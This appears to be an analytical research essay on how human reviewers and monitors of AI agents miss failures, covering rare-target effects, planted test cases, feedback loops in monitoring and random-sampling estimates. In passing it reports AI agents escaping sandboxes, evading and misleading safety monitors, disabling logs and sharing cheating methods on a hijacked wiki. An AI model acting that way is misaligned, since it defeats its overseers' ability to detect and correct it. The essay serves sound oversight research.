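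The earlier example of the five stages between a bad action and someone stopping it assumed that reviewers judge 90% of true alerts correctly. Suppose instead that their accuracy varied with the share of alerts that are true, as it did for Wolfe's volunteers, which is a big assumption for people reading text. If half the alerts were true, reviewers would recognise 93% of the true ones, and the five stages together would stop about 42 of 100 bad actions. If 1% were true, reviewers would recognise 70% of the true ones and the five stages would stop about 32, even with the same monitor recall. Removing false alarms would therefore save time and help reviewers recognise more of the true alerts.

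### Why people miss rare targets

Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the answer affects which remedies should work. One explanation is that after hundreds of empty images, people answer "absent" hastily, almost automatically, and realise too late that they saw the target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by letting searchers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared.

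The result turned out not to be a general explanation. Van Wert and colleagues later gave people the same chance to correct themselves in harder searches resembling baggage screening, but participants still missed many rare targets. Wolfe's group also forced people to respond more slowly, which should have prevented hasty answers, but it didn't help.

Another possibility is that people require stronger evidence before answering "present" when targets are rare, because "absent" is nearly always right. This shift in threshold would produce more misses and fewer false alarms. When Wolfe's group inserted bursts of frequent targets, people found more of the rare ones but also raised more false alarms, which fits this explanation. Raising the threshold is a sensible response to a low base rate, and it becomes a problem only when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

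The remaining explanation is poorer perception or search. Eye-tracking studies show that people often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to reject it than if it were common. Researchers have also disputed whether people stop searching too soon. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a 2024 paper on moving displays, argues that a rare target has to stand out more before it draws attention at all.

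Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) proposed a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty participants searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Those whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most of the statistical comparisons mind wandering explained the misses better than rarity did.

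The paper's title goes further than its evidence, though the result is plausible and rather appealing, because boredom is easier to fix than perception. In the model that included both causes, rarity still had a clear effect of its own. Each participant also saw only one of the two frequencies, and the models gave every participant a personal baseline, which can absorb a difference between the groups. A model can therefore do well without rarity even if rarity matters. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect.

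Several of these causes may operate at once, and how much each contributes may depend on the task. Pressing the wrong button by accident seems an unlikely reason for missing something in a transcript, since reading one takes minutes. It seems much more likely that reviewers skip the relevant passage, or read it and decide that it is probably fine. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on reviewers of AI agents, though it would be cheap to run.

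### Unexpected things in plain view

People in the rare-target experiments knew what they were looking for. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Vo and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether people notice something unexpected. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans. Each scan consisted of 100 to 500 images and contained about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan.

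Twenty of 24 radiologists did not report a gorilla in the images they were reviewing, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious but unexpected while attending to another task.

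*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five studies like this in radiology. Some used unexpected findings that mattered medically, such as a large breast mass, so the evidence isn't limited to objects with no medical meaning, like the gorilla. The gorilla was also dark, whereas nodules are bright, so people looking for nodules had a reason to filter it out, since ignoring dark shapes makes them good at finding bright ones.

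The same thing could happen with a checklist for agent transcripts. A reviewer checking for deleted files and leaked passwords has a reason to skip code comments, and can easily miss notes addressed to an imaginary reviewer, like those Anthropic found in February 2026. The reason given in an alert probably has a similar effect, because it directs the reviewer's attention to some parts of the transcript and, by implication, away from others.

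Finding one problem can also stop people from finding the next. Radiologists who notice one abnormality become less likely to notice others in the same image, an error researchers call satisfaction of search. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for skipping a test. The reviewer confirms the alert and closes the case, which the company records as a success, but nobody reads the later part of the run, where the agent switched off a log.

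*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes a partial defence that radiologists have. They train to report incidental findings, meaning problems other than the one the scan was for, and may follow specific search strategies to find them. This works for problems that someone has anticipated, so it wouldn't have helped them much in spotting the gorilla.

Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. These experiments are a loose guide to reading transcripts, because observers could miss a jump by looking away, while a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. The decline among Anthropic's testers is a closer match, since each prompt stayed available until the tester answered it.

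### Correct flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

There was little public evidence of such errors at an AI developer until August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags on some of its training environments. A training environment is an automatically scored task on which a model practises. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to cheat.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them or fix their problems, and a person had to decide on each flagged one. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, faulty configuration and opportunities to cheat. It put them back only after repairing them.

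Anthropic found cases in which human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say how many cases it found, who the reviewers were or why they got it wrong. It also doesn't say how many correct flags reviewers upheld, so readers can't calculate the reviewers' error rate.

Workload and unclear standards are probably better explanations than the rare-target effect. True flags can't have been very rare if more than one environment in ten had a real problem, and deciding whether a model could exploit a scoring flaw is much harder than spotting a letter T. A flaw can also look like a benign trigger when the scoring is a bit off but the task still seems useful.

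Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should reduce mistaken dismissals if the reviewers' threshold was the problem. Reviewers will also spend more time on harmless flags, which could lengthen the backlog that may have caused the hurried decisions. Anthropic expects that working more closely with the environments' owners will make flags more precise, and the stricter criteria probably depend on that improvement.

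One experiment suggests what could happen when reviewers miss exploitable training environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Because the training concentrated these environments, the experiment doesn't show what a few missed ones would do in a normal mix. Anthropic's production models did not behave this way in the same simulations, but the company suspects that imperfect quality control contributed to its real incidents.

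### Planted cases, second readers and breaks

Airports in many countries test baggage screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. The system was built for training and supervision, but planted targets can also improve detection directly.

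*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students searching for letters. In one experiment, the students looked for two rare targets, a T and an O, among similar shapes. The researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays and told the students afterwards where each planted target had been. The students got better at finding the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 1%.

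The improvement depended on which letter the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, people found more real Ts but no more real Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain why: people looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but they did not inspect more of the display.

The main weakness of planted cases for agent monitoring is that a company can't plant a failure nobody has thought of. Planting sandbox escapes will probably make reviewers better at noticing them, but the experiment gives no reason to expect reviewers to get better at noticing unforeseen failures. Some variety does help. Wolfe's group planted guns and knives that differed from the real targets, and detection still improved, so a company could plant many kinds of failure and change them often.

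Planted cases and second readers also use up reading time. Suppose that a team can do 200 readings, that one run in ten is bad, and that two readers miss things independently. The table uses the detection rates from Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, 68.0% without planted targets and 75.6% with them.

| Use of 200 readings | Real runs read | Bad runs among them | Share found | Bad runs found |
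|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader per run | 200 | 20 | 68.0% | 13.6 |
| A quarter of the readings are planted cases | 150 | 15 | 75.6% | 11.3 |
| Two readers per run | 100 | 10 | 89.8% | 9.0 |

Both remedies raise accuracy but lower the number of bad runs found. At these rates, planted cases would increase that number only if they took up less than about 10% of the reading, and using fewer of them would probably help accuracy less. Both remedies compare better if the queue is ranked by a good score, because the runs left unread are then the least suspicious.

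But planted cases can also measure how often reviewers miss problems, which may justify the effort. Suppose a company adds five planted cases to the 50 transcripts its reviewers read each week. After a year it would have 260 results. If reviewers missed 30% of them, the company would know their miss rate on such cases to within about six percentage points. If Anthropic had done this with its training environments, it might have found the wrongful dismissals earlier.

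The evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it didn't. Real pairs also do worse than the table assumes, because two people with the same training and checklist tend to miss the same things. Since 20 of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, two chosen at random would both miss it about 69% of the time. A second reader seems most useful for a small number of important decisions, such as dismissing a severe alert, and only if that person doesn't know what the first one decided.

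Rotation and breaks make sense because attention declines over time, but less direct evidence supports them. If mind wandering is as important as Dewis and colleagues suggest, breaks should help. However, the analyst who takes over lacks context, and Ndichu and colleagues describe handovers as the point where fatigue peaks. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted cases to decide when someone needs a break, which is better than a fixed schedule if the cases are frequent enough to reveal a drop in performance within a shift.

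Other remedies have had some success. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although a target's frequency mattered more than its reward. False feedback about performance can also help, but reviewers who catch their employer lying about their errors may stop trusting real feedback.

### AI triage

Letting software do more of the triage would reduce reviewers' load. If the rare-target effect applies, they should also read the queue more accurately when more of its alerts are true. Even simple methods can improve the order of the alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored each alert by its severity, how many other alerts the same machine had raised, how varied those alerts were, how rare the type of alert was, and whether it recurred at regular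 intervals. Some combinations of these factors reached an average AUROC of 0.92 across eight sets of alerts, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

Companies using this approach had already reported large benefits, including an 80% cut in alerts in one case and an 800-fold cut in another. The new test is much better evidence than those anecdotes, but it measured the order of the alerts and involved no analysts, so it doesn't show that people became less tired or missed fewer attacks. Most of the data came from test networks with staged attacks. The features are also biased. Prioritizing rare types of alert should help with unfamiliar failures, but prioritizing machines that raise many alerts makes it harder to catch an agent that quietly does one harmful thing.

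More elaborate AI systems reportedly save analysts even more work. In one evaluation that Ndichu and colleagues review, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by about 90%. In a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts, those who used it were 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft was testing its own product and the trial was not blinded, so Ndichu and colleagues give its results less weight than independent evidence. Only a few of the 87 main studies in their survey tested a system in a working SOC.

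AI triage isn't prone to boredom, but it has its own blind spots. Attackers who understand the filter can make their actions look benign, and Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of filters in real use seldom report defences against this. AI agents may even deceive a monitor unintentionally. Claude Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's offline monitor after apparently persuading itself that its surroundings were simulated.

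The filter's explanations can also mislead. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviews 189 papers on AI in security operations and reports that 88% relied on models that don't explain their output. A language model can always write an explanation, but it may be wrong, like the reasons the small Llama monitor gave for its correct alarms. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. If the summary is persuasive, the reviewer may also approve the AI's mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias.

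How a company divides the work between the AI and the reviewer therefore matters. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: automation, where the AI decides alone; augmentation, where it helps a person decide; and collaboration, where each adjusts to the other. They trace this scheme partly to a 2025 review of alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues, and find that nearly all the research concerns automation and augmentation. In both, the person usually sees what the AI selects. If the AI closes harmless alerts and links the rest to their original transcripts, the reviewer has a fair chance to disagree with it.

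## How past findings steer future monitoring

When a reviewer confirms that a run was bad, the company may write a new rule, add the run to a classifier's training data or read more runs of the same kind. Past findings therefore influence where monitors and people look next, and so which failures they can find.

This can mislead a company even if every reviewer judges correctly. Suppose its agents write code and do web research, but its reviewers read mostly coding runs. They will find mostly coding failures. When the company next sets its priorities, coding will look dangerous and web research will look safe, although hardly anyone has checked it.

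### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lakkaraju and colleagues named a general version of this the selective labels problem in 2017. A label is the recorded outcome that shows whether a decision was right, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. In the standard example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if the judge releases that person. Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in a 2018 study of whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges in New York. They had no outcome to check when the algorithm would have released someone the judge had jailed.

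The agent runs with reliable labels are mostly those that someone opened, so a classifier trained on them learns from cases that an earlier monitor selected. Statisticians have corrections for selected data, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these commonly assume every case had some chance of entering the data. This is rarely true in agent monitoring. If a monitor always scores a certain kind of run as harmless, reviewers never open those runs, and the training data contains none of them.

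Companies that monitor AI agents have a big advantage over judges who decide bail, because they can go back and look for what they missed. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done, whereas Anthropic found its January incident by reading stored transcripts in August. Blocked actions are more like jailed defendants, because when a classifier stops a command, people have to infer what the command would have done.

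### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically where this kind of loop leads. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police departments use the forecasts to direct patrols. In the simplest version of the model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, represented by red and black balls in an urn.

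Each day the officer draws a ball at random from the urn, visits the neighbourhood its colour represents and puts the ball back. The officer adds another ball of the same colour only after finding a crime there. The mix of balls therefore records past finds and sets the odds of the next visit.

In an invented example, AI agents have the same true rate of bad runs in coding and web research, one in ten. Reviewers read 100 runs each round, divided between the two kinds of work in proportion to the bad runs already found, and they start with one of each. In the first round, by luck, they find seven bad coding runs and three bad web runs. In every later round, they find the average number for the runs they read, rounded to whole runs.

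| Round | Runs read (coding, web) | Bad runs found (coding, web) | All finds so far (coding, web) | Coding's share of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 7, 3 | 8, 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 67, 33 | 7, 3 | 15, 7 | 68% |
| 3 | 68, 32 | 7, 3 | 22, 10 | 69% |
| 4 | 69, 31 | 7, 3 | 29, 13 | 69% |

Coding keeps more than two-thirds of the attention even though it is no riskier. Later rounds don't correct the imbalance from the first, because reading twice as many coding runs turns up about twice as many bad ones. Chance could plausibly produce that first imbalance, since ten finds will split seven to three or more unevenly about one time in three.

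With equal rates, the share of attention eventually settles down, but chance decides where. If the urn starts with $n_r$ red and $n_b$ black balls, the final share of red follows a beta distribution, a standard probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{final share of red} \sim \text{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$$

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the share typically ends up within about 11 percentage points of 50%. A larger starting record leaves less to chance, but it also preserves any bias already in it. An urn that starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones will probably stay near 90% red, even if the neighbourhoods are identical.

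### When one rate is slightly higher

Now let the officer find a crime on a fraction $\lambda_A$ of visits to neighbourhood A and $\lambda_B$ of visits to B. If the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$P(\text{next find is in A}) = \frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

The area with the higher rate gains a little more than its current share each time. Ensign and colleagues prove that its share eventually approaches 100%, whatever the starting mix. With rates of 10% and 11%, nearly all visits end up in the area with the 11% rate, although dividing visits in proportion to the rates would give it only about 52%.

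"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. If finds arrive at their average rates, the two totals grow according to

$$\frac{n_B}{n_B(0)} = \left(\frac{n_A}{n_A(0)}\right)^{\lambda_B/\lambda_A}$$

where $n_A(0)$ and $n_B(0)$ are the starting numbers. Applied to agent runs, and starting from ten finds of each kind, this gives the number of runs people must read before the riskier task gets a given share of attention:

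| Share going to the riskier task | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 13,000 | about 225 |
| 67% | about 290,000 | 500 |
| 90% | about 3 trillion | 9,600 |

At 50 readings a week, roughly Anthropic's review budget, a difference in risk of 10% versus 11% would take five years to move the split to 60% and more than a century to move it to 67%. So for human reviewers, a small difference in risk matters less than the records they start with and what they happen to find early. When one task is twice as risky as the other, the split shifts fast enough to matter, and AI reviewers that read millions of runs would shift it even faster.

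Forgetting old cases also speeds up this feedback loop. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round, because the policing software PredPol trains on a limited period of past data. This keeps the urn small, so each new find shifts the odds more. If a monitoring team relied on roughly its latest 100 finds, the 11% task would reach a 90% share after about 22,000 readings instead of 3 trillion. A colour can also disappear from the urn, after which nobody visits the area it represents.

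### Drug crime in Oakland

Before the urn model, Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the loop by simulating drug policing in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's records and compared the result with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), describes the loop as a way software can amplify biases already present in policing.

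Ensign and colleagues reused these data to compare two areas. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, 87 times as many as the 7 in a randomly chosen area, but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. Dividing patrols between the two in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 61% of them to the first area. In a simulation using an urn model, that area's share of patrols rose to 100%.

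The simulation improved when it included crimes that residents report, which reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. With equal weight on reported crimes and crimes found by patrols, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 66%, which is still too high, but only by five percentage points. Complaints from users and discoveries by outsiders could similarly improve a company's monitoring of agents.

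The improvement depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate in every area, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. Reports about agents are probably uneven too. A user will complain about a deleted database, but may never learn that an agent switched off a log.

### Giving less weight to finds from busy areas

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. After each find, the officer draws a second ball and records the find only if that ball is the other colour. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the officer drops 90% of the finds there and only 10% of the finds in B. This cancels the advantage A gets from having more patrols.

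A company can get the same effect without discarding anything by dividing the finds of each kind by the probability of looking there. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians use when some people are likelier than others to be in a sample. In the fourth round of the example, the reviewers found seven bad coding runs with 69% of their attention and three bad web runs with 31%:

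$$\frac{7}{0.69} \approx 10.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{0.31} \approx 9.7$$

The weighted finds are almost equal, as they should be. Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to the data going into PredPol, without needing to change the software. Its predictions then centred on the right ratio, although they still varied a lot between simulations.

The correction should apply only to the tally that guides future monitoring. A company still needs the full details of every failure it finds so it can repair the damage and improve its detectors.

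The correction fails when the chance of looking is zero, because there are no finds to weight, so it doesn't suit ordinary targeted review. If people read only the 50 highest-scoring runs each week, every other run has no chance of being selected. Even when the chance is small but not zero, the results are erratic. A find in an area that gets 1% of the attention counts as 100 finds, so one lucky discovery can redirect a whole team.

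The corrected urn also assumes that reviewers are equally good at spotting failures in every task. Suppose they recognise 80% of bad coding runs but only 20% of bad web runs, perhaps because they have more experience with code. If both tasks are equally risky, the corrected urn will still send 80% of the readings to coding, because it corrects for how often reviewers look at each task but not for how often they miss the failures they look at.

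### Is the model fair?

The officer in the urn model counts finds but not visits. A competent monitoring team would count both, see seven bad runs in 69 readings and three in 31, and conclude that both rates are about 10%. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about public data. A raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how widely they use the system and how often each use does harm. The paper proposes estimating trends in harm and in use separately, and its scheme includes an "unclassifiable" category.

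Recording the number of readings removes most of the error in the example, but small samples can still mislead. If one web run in ten is bad, a team that reads ten will find no bad runs about 35% of the time. If it then stops reading web runs, it won't discover its mistake.

The policing model's goal is also open to dispute. Ensign and colleagues want police attention to match each area's share of crime. Someone who only wants to find as many bad runs as possible should read only the riskier task. At rates of 10% and 11%, that yields 11 finds per 100 readings, compared with about 10.5 if readings are split in proportion to the rates. So the runaway outcome doesn't reduce the number of finds as long as the rates stay fixed and reviewers know which is higher. But agents change with every new model, and a team that has stopped reading web runs won't notice if they become more dangerous than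 coding runs.

Evidence from real policing is limited. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac's study did not use any predictions that police had actually received. The Oakland example also tests the algorithm on drug crimes, which PredPol told Mic it doesn't predict because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*).

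*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) looked for bias in a randomised trial in Los Angeles. According to The Markup, which attributes the research to PredPol's founders, they concluded that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether software or human analysts had chosen the patrol areas. This is decent evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but weak evidence against a feedback loop, because the analysts presumably relied on past crime records too, so both methods could have been subject to the same loop.

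### Evidence from AI monitoring

No published study seems to have tracked what one developer's monitor looks for over time and compared it with what that developer's agents were doing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question how investigations of past failures should inform monitoring. The argument that AI monitoring drifts towards familiar failures therefore relies on the analogy with policing and on accounts of incidents.

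Those accounts do show that the number of known failures depends on how hard people search. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic, Google and Meta to search their own records, and that all three found similar behaviour. One of the article's sources estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the count kept rising as staff read more logs.

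A chart of these incidents by date of discovery would show a surge after July 2026, even if agents had behaved no worse than before. Outside researchers found many of the incidents, and some had gone unnoticed for months. In one case, agents took over a largely abandoned German wiki and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour.

Whole categories of activity can also be missing from a company's records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found in a pilot assessment that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered neither traffic outside Claude Code nor any calls to subagents (agents that do part of another agent's work). The monitoring therefore could not have recorded subagent failures, however common they were.

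OpenAI and Anthropic left hacking tests largely unmonitored because they trusted the sandbox. Neither has said that a clean record influenced the decision, so none of this proves that past findings caused the gaps. The lack of monitoring may have prolonged that trust, since tests that no one reviews produce little evidence against it. But OpenAI did receive warnings in May and June, and it failed to act on them.

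The response to the incidents also differs from the urn model in one respect. In the model, each find narrows attention, but these finds led Anthropic to look in many more places. The second search in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) went far beyond hacking tests, though Anthropic was still searching for internet access, and so for much the same kind of failure.

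How far an investigation spreads also depends on who controls it. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from widening the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. According to Seetharaman and colleagues, the inquiry found evidence of other incidents anyway.

There is some evidence that monitors can recognise failures beyond those in earlier reports. OpenAI says in its technical report that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. If so, the placement of the company's safeguards was a bigger problem than their ability to recognise failures. IT Brief Australia noted that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents also found incidents that employees had not reported. Both are OpenAI's own claims, and neither shows how its monitors' targets have changed over time.

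A developer could study this with records it probably already has: the dated versions of its monitors' rules and prompts, the number of runs read for each kind of task, and a random sample of runs from each period. If monitoring drifted, the kinds of failure in the alerts would increasingly differ from those in the sample.

### Using past failures without relying on them alone

Governance advice can make it routine for a company to look hardest where it has already found problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring systems with higher risk ratings more often and in more detail, and updating the monitoring plan when new risk signals emerge. That is sensible, but new signals mostly emerge where someone is already monitoring. The paper also recommends targets for the mean time to detection, an average that can include only detected incidents. Anthropic's slowest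 known detection took about seven months, and that incident could not have counted towards such an average before August 2026, because nobody had detected it yet.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests ranking users' failure reports by frequency and business impact. It also recommends that companies have experts regularly read a sample of runs, which could reveal failures that no user reported. The sample has to include runs that looked unremarkable, or the experts will only review runs like those the monitor already selects.

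Past failures are worth studying closely because AI failures cluster, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. PredPol's algorithm models crimes in a similar way, rather like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the expected rate of others nearby. A company that ignored such patterns would waste most of what it learns from an investigation.

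Learning from old cases can also help with somewhat different ones, as it did when Anthropic strengthened its auto-mode classifier against Apollo's attacks. A company can get these benefits and still do some monitoring that isn't guided by past findings. If Anthropic's reviewers chose five of their 50 weekly transcripts at random, they would still have 45 for the cases that look most suspicious.

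## Using random samples to estimate what was missed

A company that reviews five random transcripts a week reads 260 a year. If reviewers find nothing wrong in them, the company can estimate an upper limit on how common failures are across all its runs, including those that every monitor scored as harmless. It can't get that limit by reading only suspicious transcripts, no matter how many it reads.

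### What a clean sample rules out

If a share $p$ of all runs is bad, the chance that $n$ random runs include no bad ones is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if reviewers find no failures in n random runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If they find none in 3,000 runs, the bound is about 0.1%, so a collection of 10 million runs could still contain about 10,000 bad ones. With 260 clean transcripts, the bound is about 1.2%, so a platform that produces 50 million transcripts a week could still produce more than half a million bad ones every week.

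The rule also helps interpret published test results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found none of the misconduct it tested for in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a rate of about one in 900.

The bound assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If their recall is $r$, only a share $pr$ of runs will produce a recognised failure, so the bound becomes $3/(nr)$:

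| Reviewers' recall | Upper bound after 3,000 clean reads | Bad runs this allows in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 12,500 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 50,000 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to plan a study in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. To rule out a failure rate of 5%, a perfect reviewer would have to find no failures in 59 transcripts, a reviewer with 80% recall in about 75, and one with 50% recall in 119. Nobody knows a reviewer's recall for unanticipated failures, because planted cases can measure it only for failures that someone has thought of. The true bound is therefore probably worse than the calculated one.

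The bound also depends on how the team draws the sample. If it picks 30 evaluations at random and reads 100 runs from each, the 3,000 reads may provide no more information than 30 independent reads, because agents in the same evaluation tend to fail together, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. In that worst case, the bound is about 10%.

### Counting each find by its chance of selection

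A company with a decent monitor won't want to read purely at random, and it doesn't have to. Suppose that a monitor scores 10,000 runs. The team reads all 1,000 high-scoring ones and finds 20 failures. It also reads a random 90 of the other 9,000 and finds one. Each of those 90 runs had a 1-in-100 chance of selection, so the single failure stands for about 100:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{\text{failures found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i} = \frac{20}{1} + \frac{1}{0.01} = 120$$

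Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that run $i$ would be sampled. This is again the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, but applied to single runs.

Targeted review alone would have found 20 failures. The random sample of 90 lower-scoring runs contained one more, which raises the estimated total to 120 and suggests that the high-scoring group held only a sixth of all failures. Most of that estimate depends on a single transcript. It would have been 20 if the sample had contained no failures, and 220 if it had contained two. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 23 to 560, so the high-scoring group could hold anywhere from 4% to 89% of all failures. If the team read 900 of the lower-scoring runs and found ten failures, the estimate would still be 120, but the interval would narrow to roughly 70 to 200.

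Mohl and colleagues' study shows how much the weights can matter. They built AI scanners that search agents' transcripts for flaws in benchmarks, such as instructions so vague about the answer format that a correct answer could fail. People then checked some of the transcripts, deliberately including a larger share of the flagged ones. They confirmed 20 problems with unclear answer formats, of which the scanner based on GPT-5.4 had flagged 14, an unweighted recall of 70%. Weighting lowered the recall to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%, because each missed problem stood for many unflagged transcripts that nobody had checked.

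The interval is wide because precise estimates of recall require many confirmed failures. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 and struggled to find that many. Finding 100 by random reading takes about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a failure, and about 100 million if one in a million does.

Weighting can't account for runs that have no chance of selection. If the team had skipped the 9,000 lower-scoring runs, it would still have known they existed. Runs missing from the list, like the subagent calls that METR found outside Anthropic's internal monitoring, are more dangerous because the team may not know about them. If 500 failures occurred in such runs, the estimate in the example would still be 120, and its interval would be no wider because it reflects only the random variation from sampling the list.

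### Reading more of the runs that could do serious harm

The chance of selection can also depend on what a run could damage. Suppose that a team has time to read 100 of 10,000 runs. In 500 of them the agent can change a live database, and in the other 9,500 it can only edit a scratch folder. A simple random sample would include about five of the database runs. If the team gives each database run 19 times the weight, half of its reading goes to them:

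| | Database runs read | Upper bound if all are clean | Other runs read | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 5 of 500 | 45% | 95 of 9,500 | 3% |
| Weighted by harm | 50 of 500 | 6% | 50 of 9,500 | 6% |

The team learns far more about the runs that could hurt it and somewhat less about the rest. It can still estimate the total number of failures by counting each failure it finds in a database run as 10 failures and each one it finds in any other run as 190.

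Pinterest uses a sampling system of this kind to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item $j$ the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of times users saw the item and $s_j$ is a risk score from the company's safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every item's chance above zero. An agent developer could replace views with the damage that a run could do.

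The risk score affects only which items Pinterest checks, and a separate AI model decides whether they break a rule. In three policy areas, using the score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers severely degraded the score in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the interval grew 63% wider.

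Relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval. In the same simulation, setting $\gamma$ to 1 made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did, but setting it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1. With so much weight on high scores, the occasional violation with a low score counts for a very large number of others. An unfamiliar failure with a low suspicion score would have the same effect in an audit of agents.

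Mistaken alarms also distort these estimates, more than one might expect. Suppose that 0.1% of items really break a rule, and that the labeller recognises 90% of them but also wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items. It will report a rate of 0.19%, nearly twice the truth. If the company knows the labeller's recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, it can correct the reported rate:

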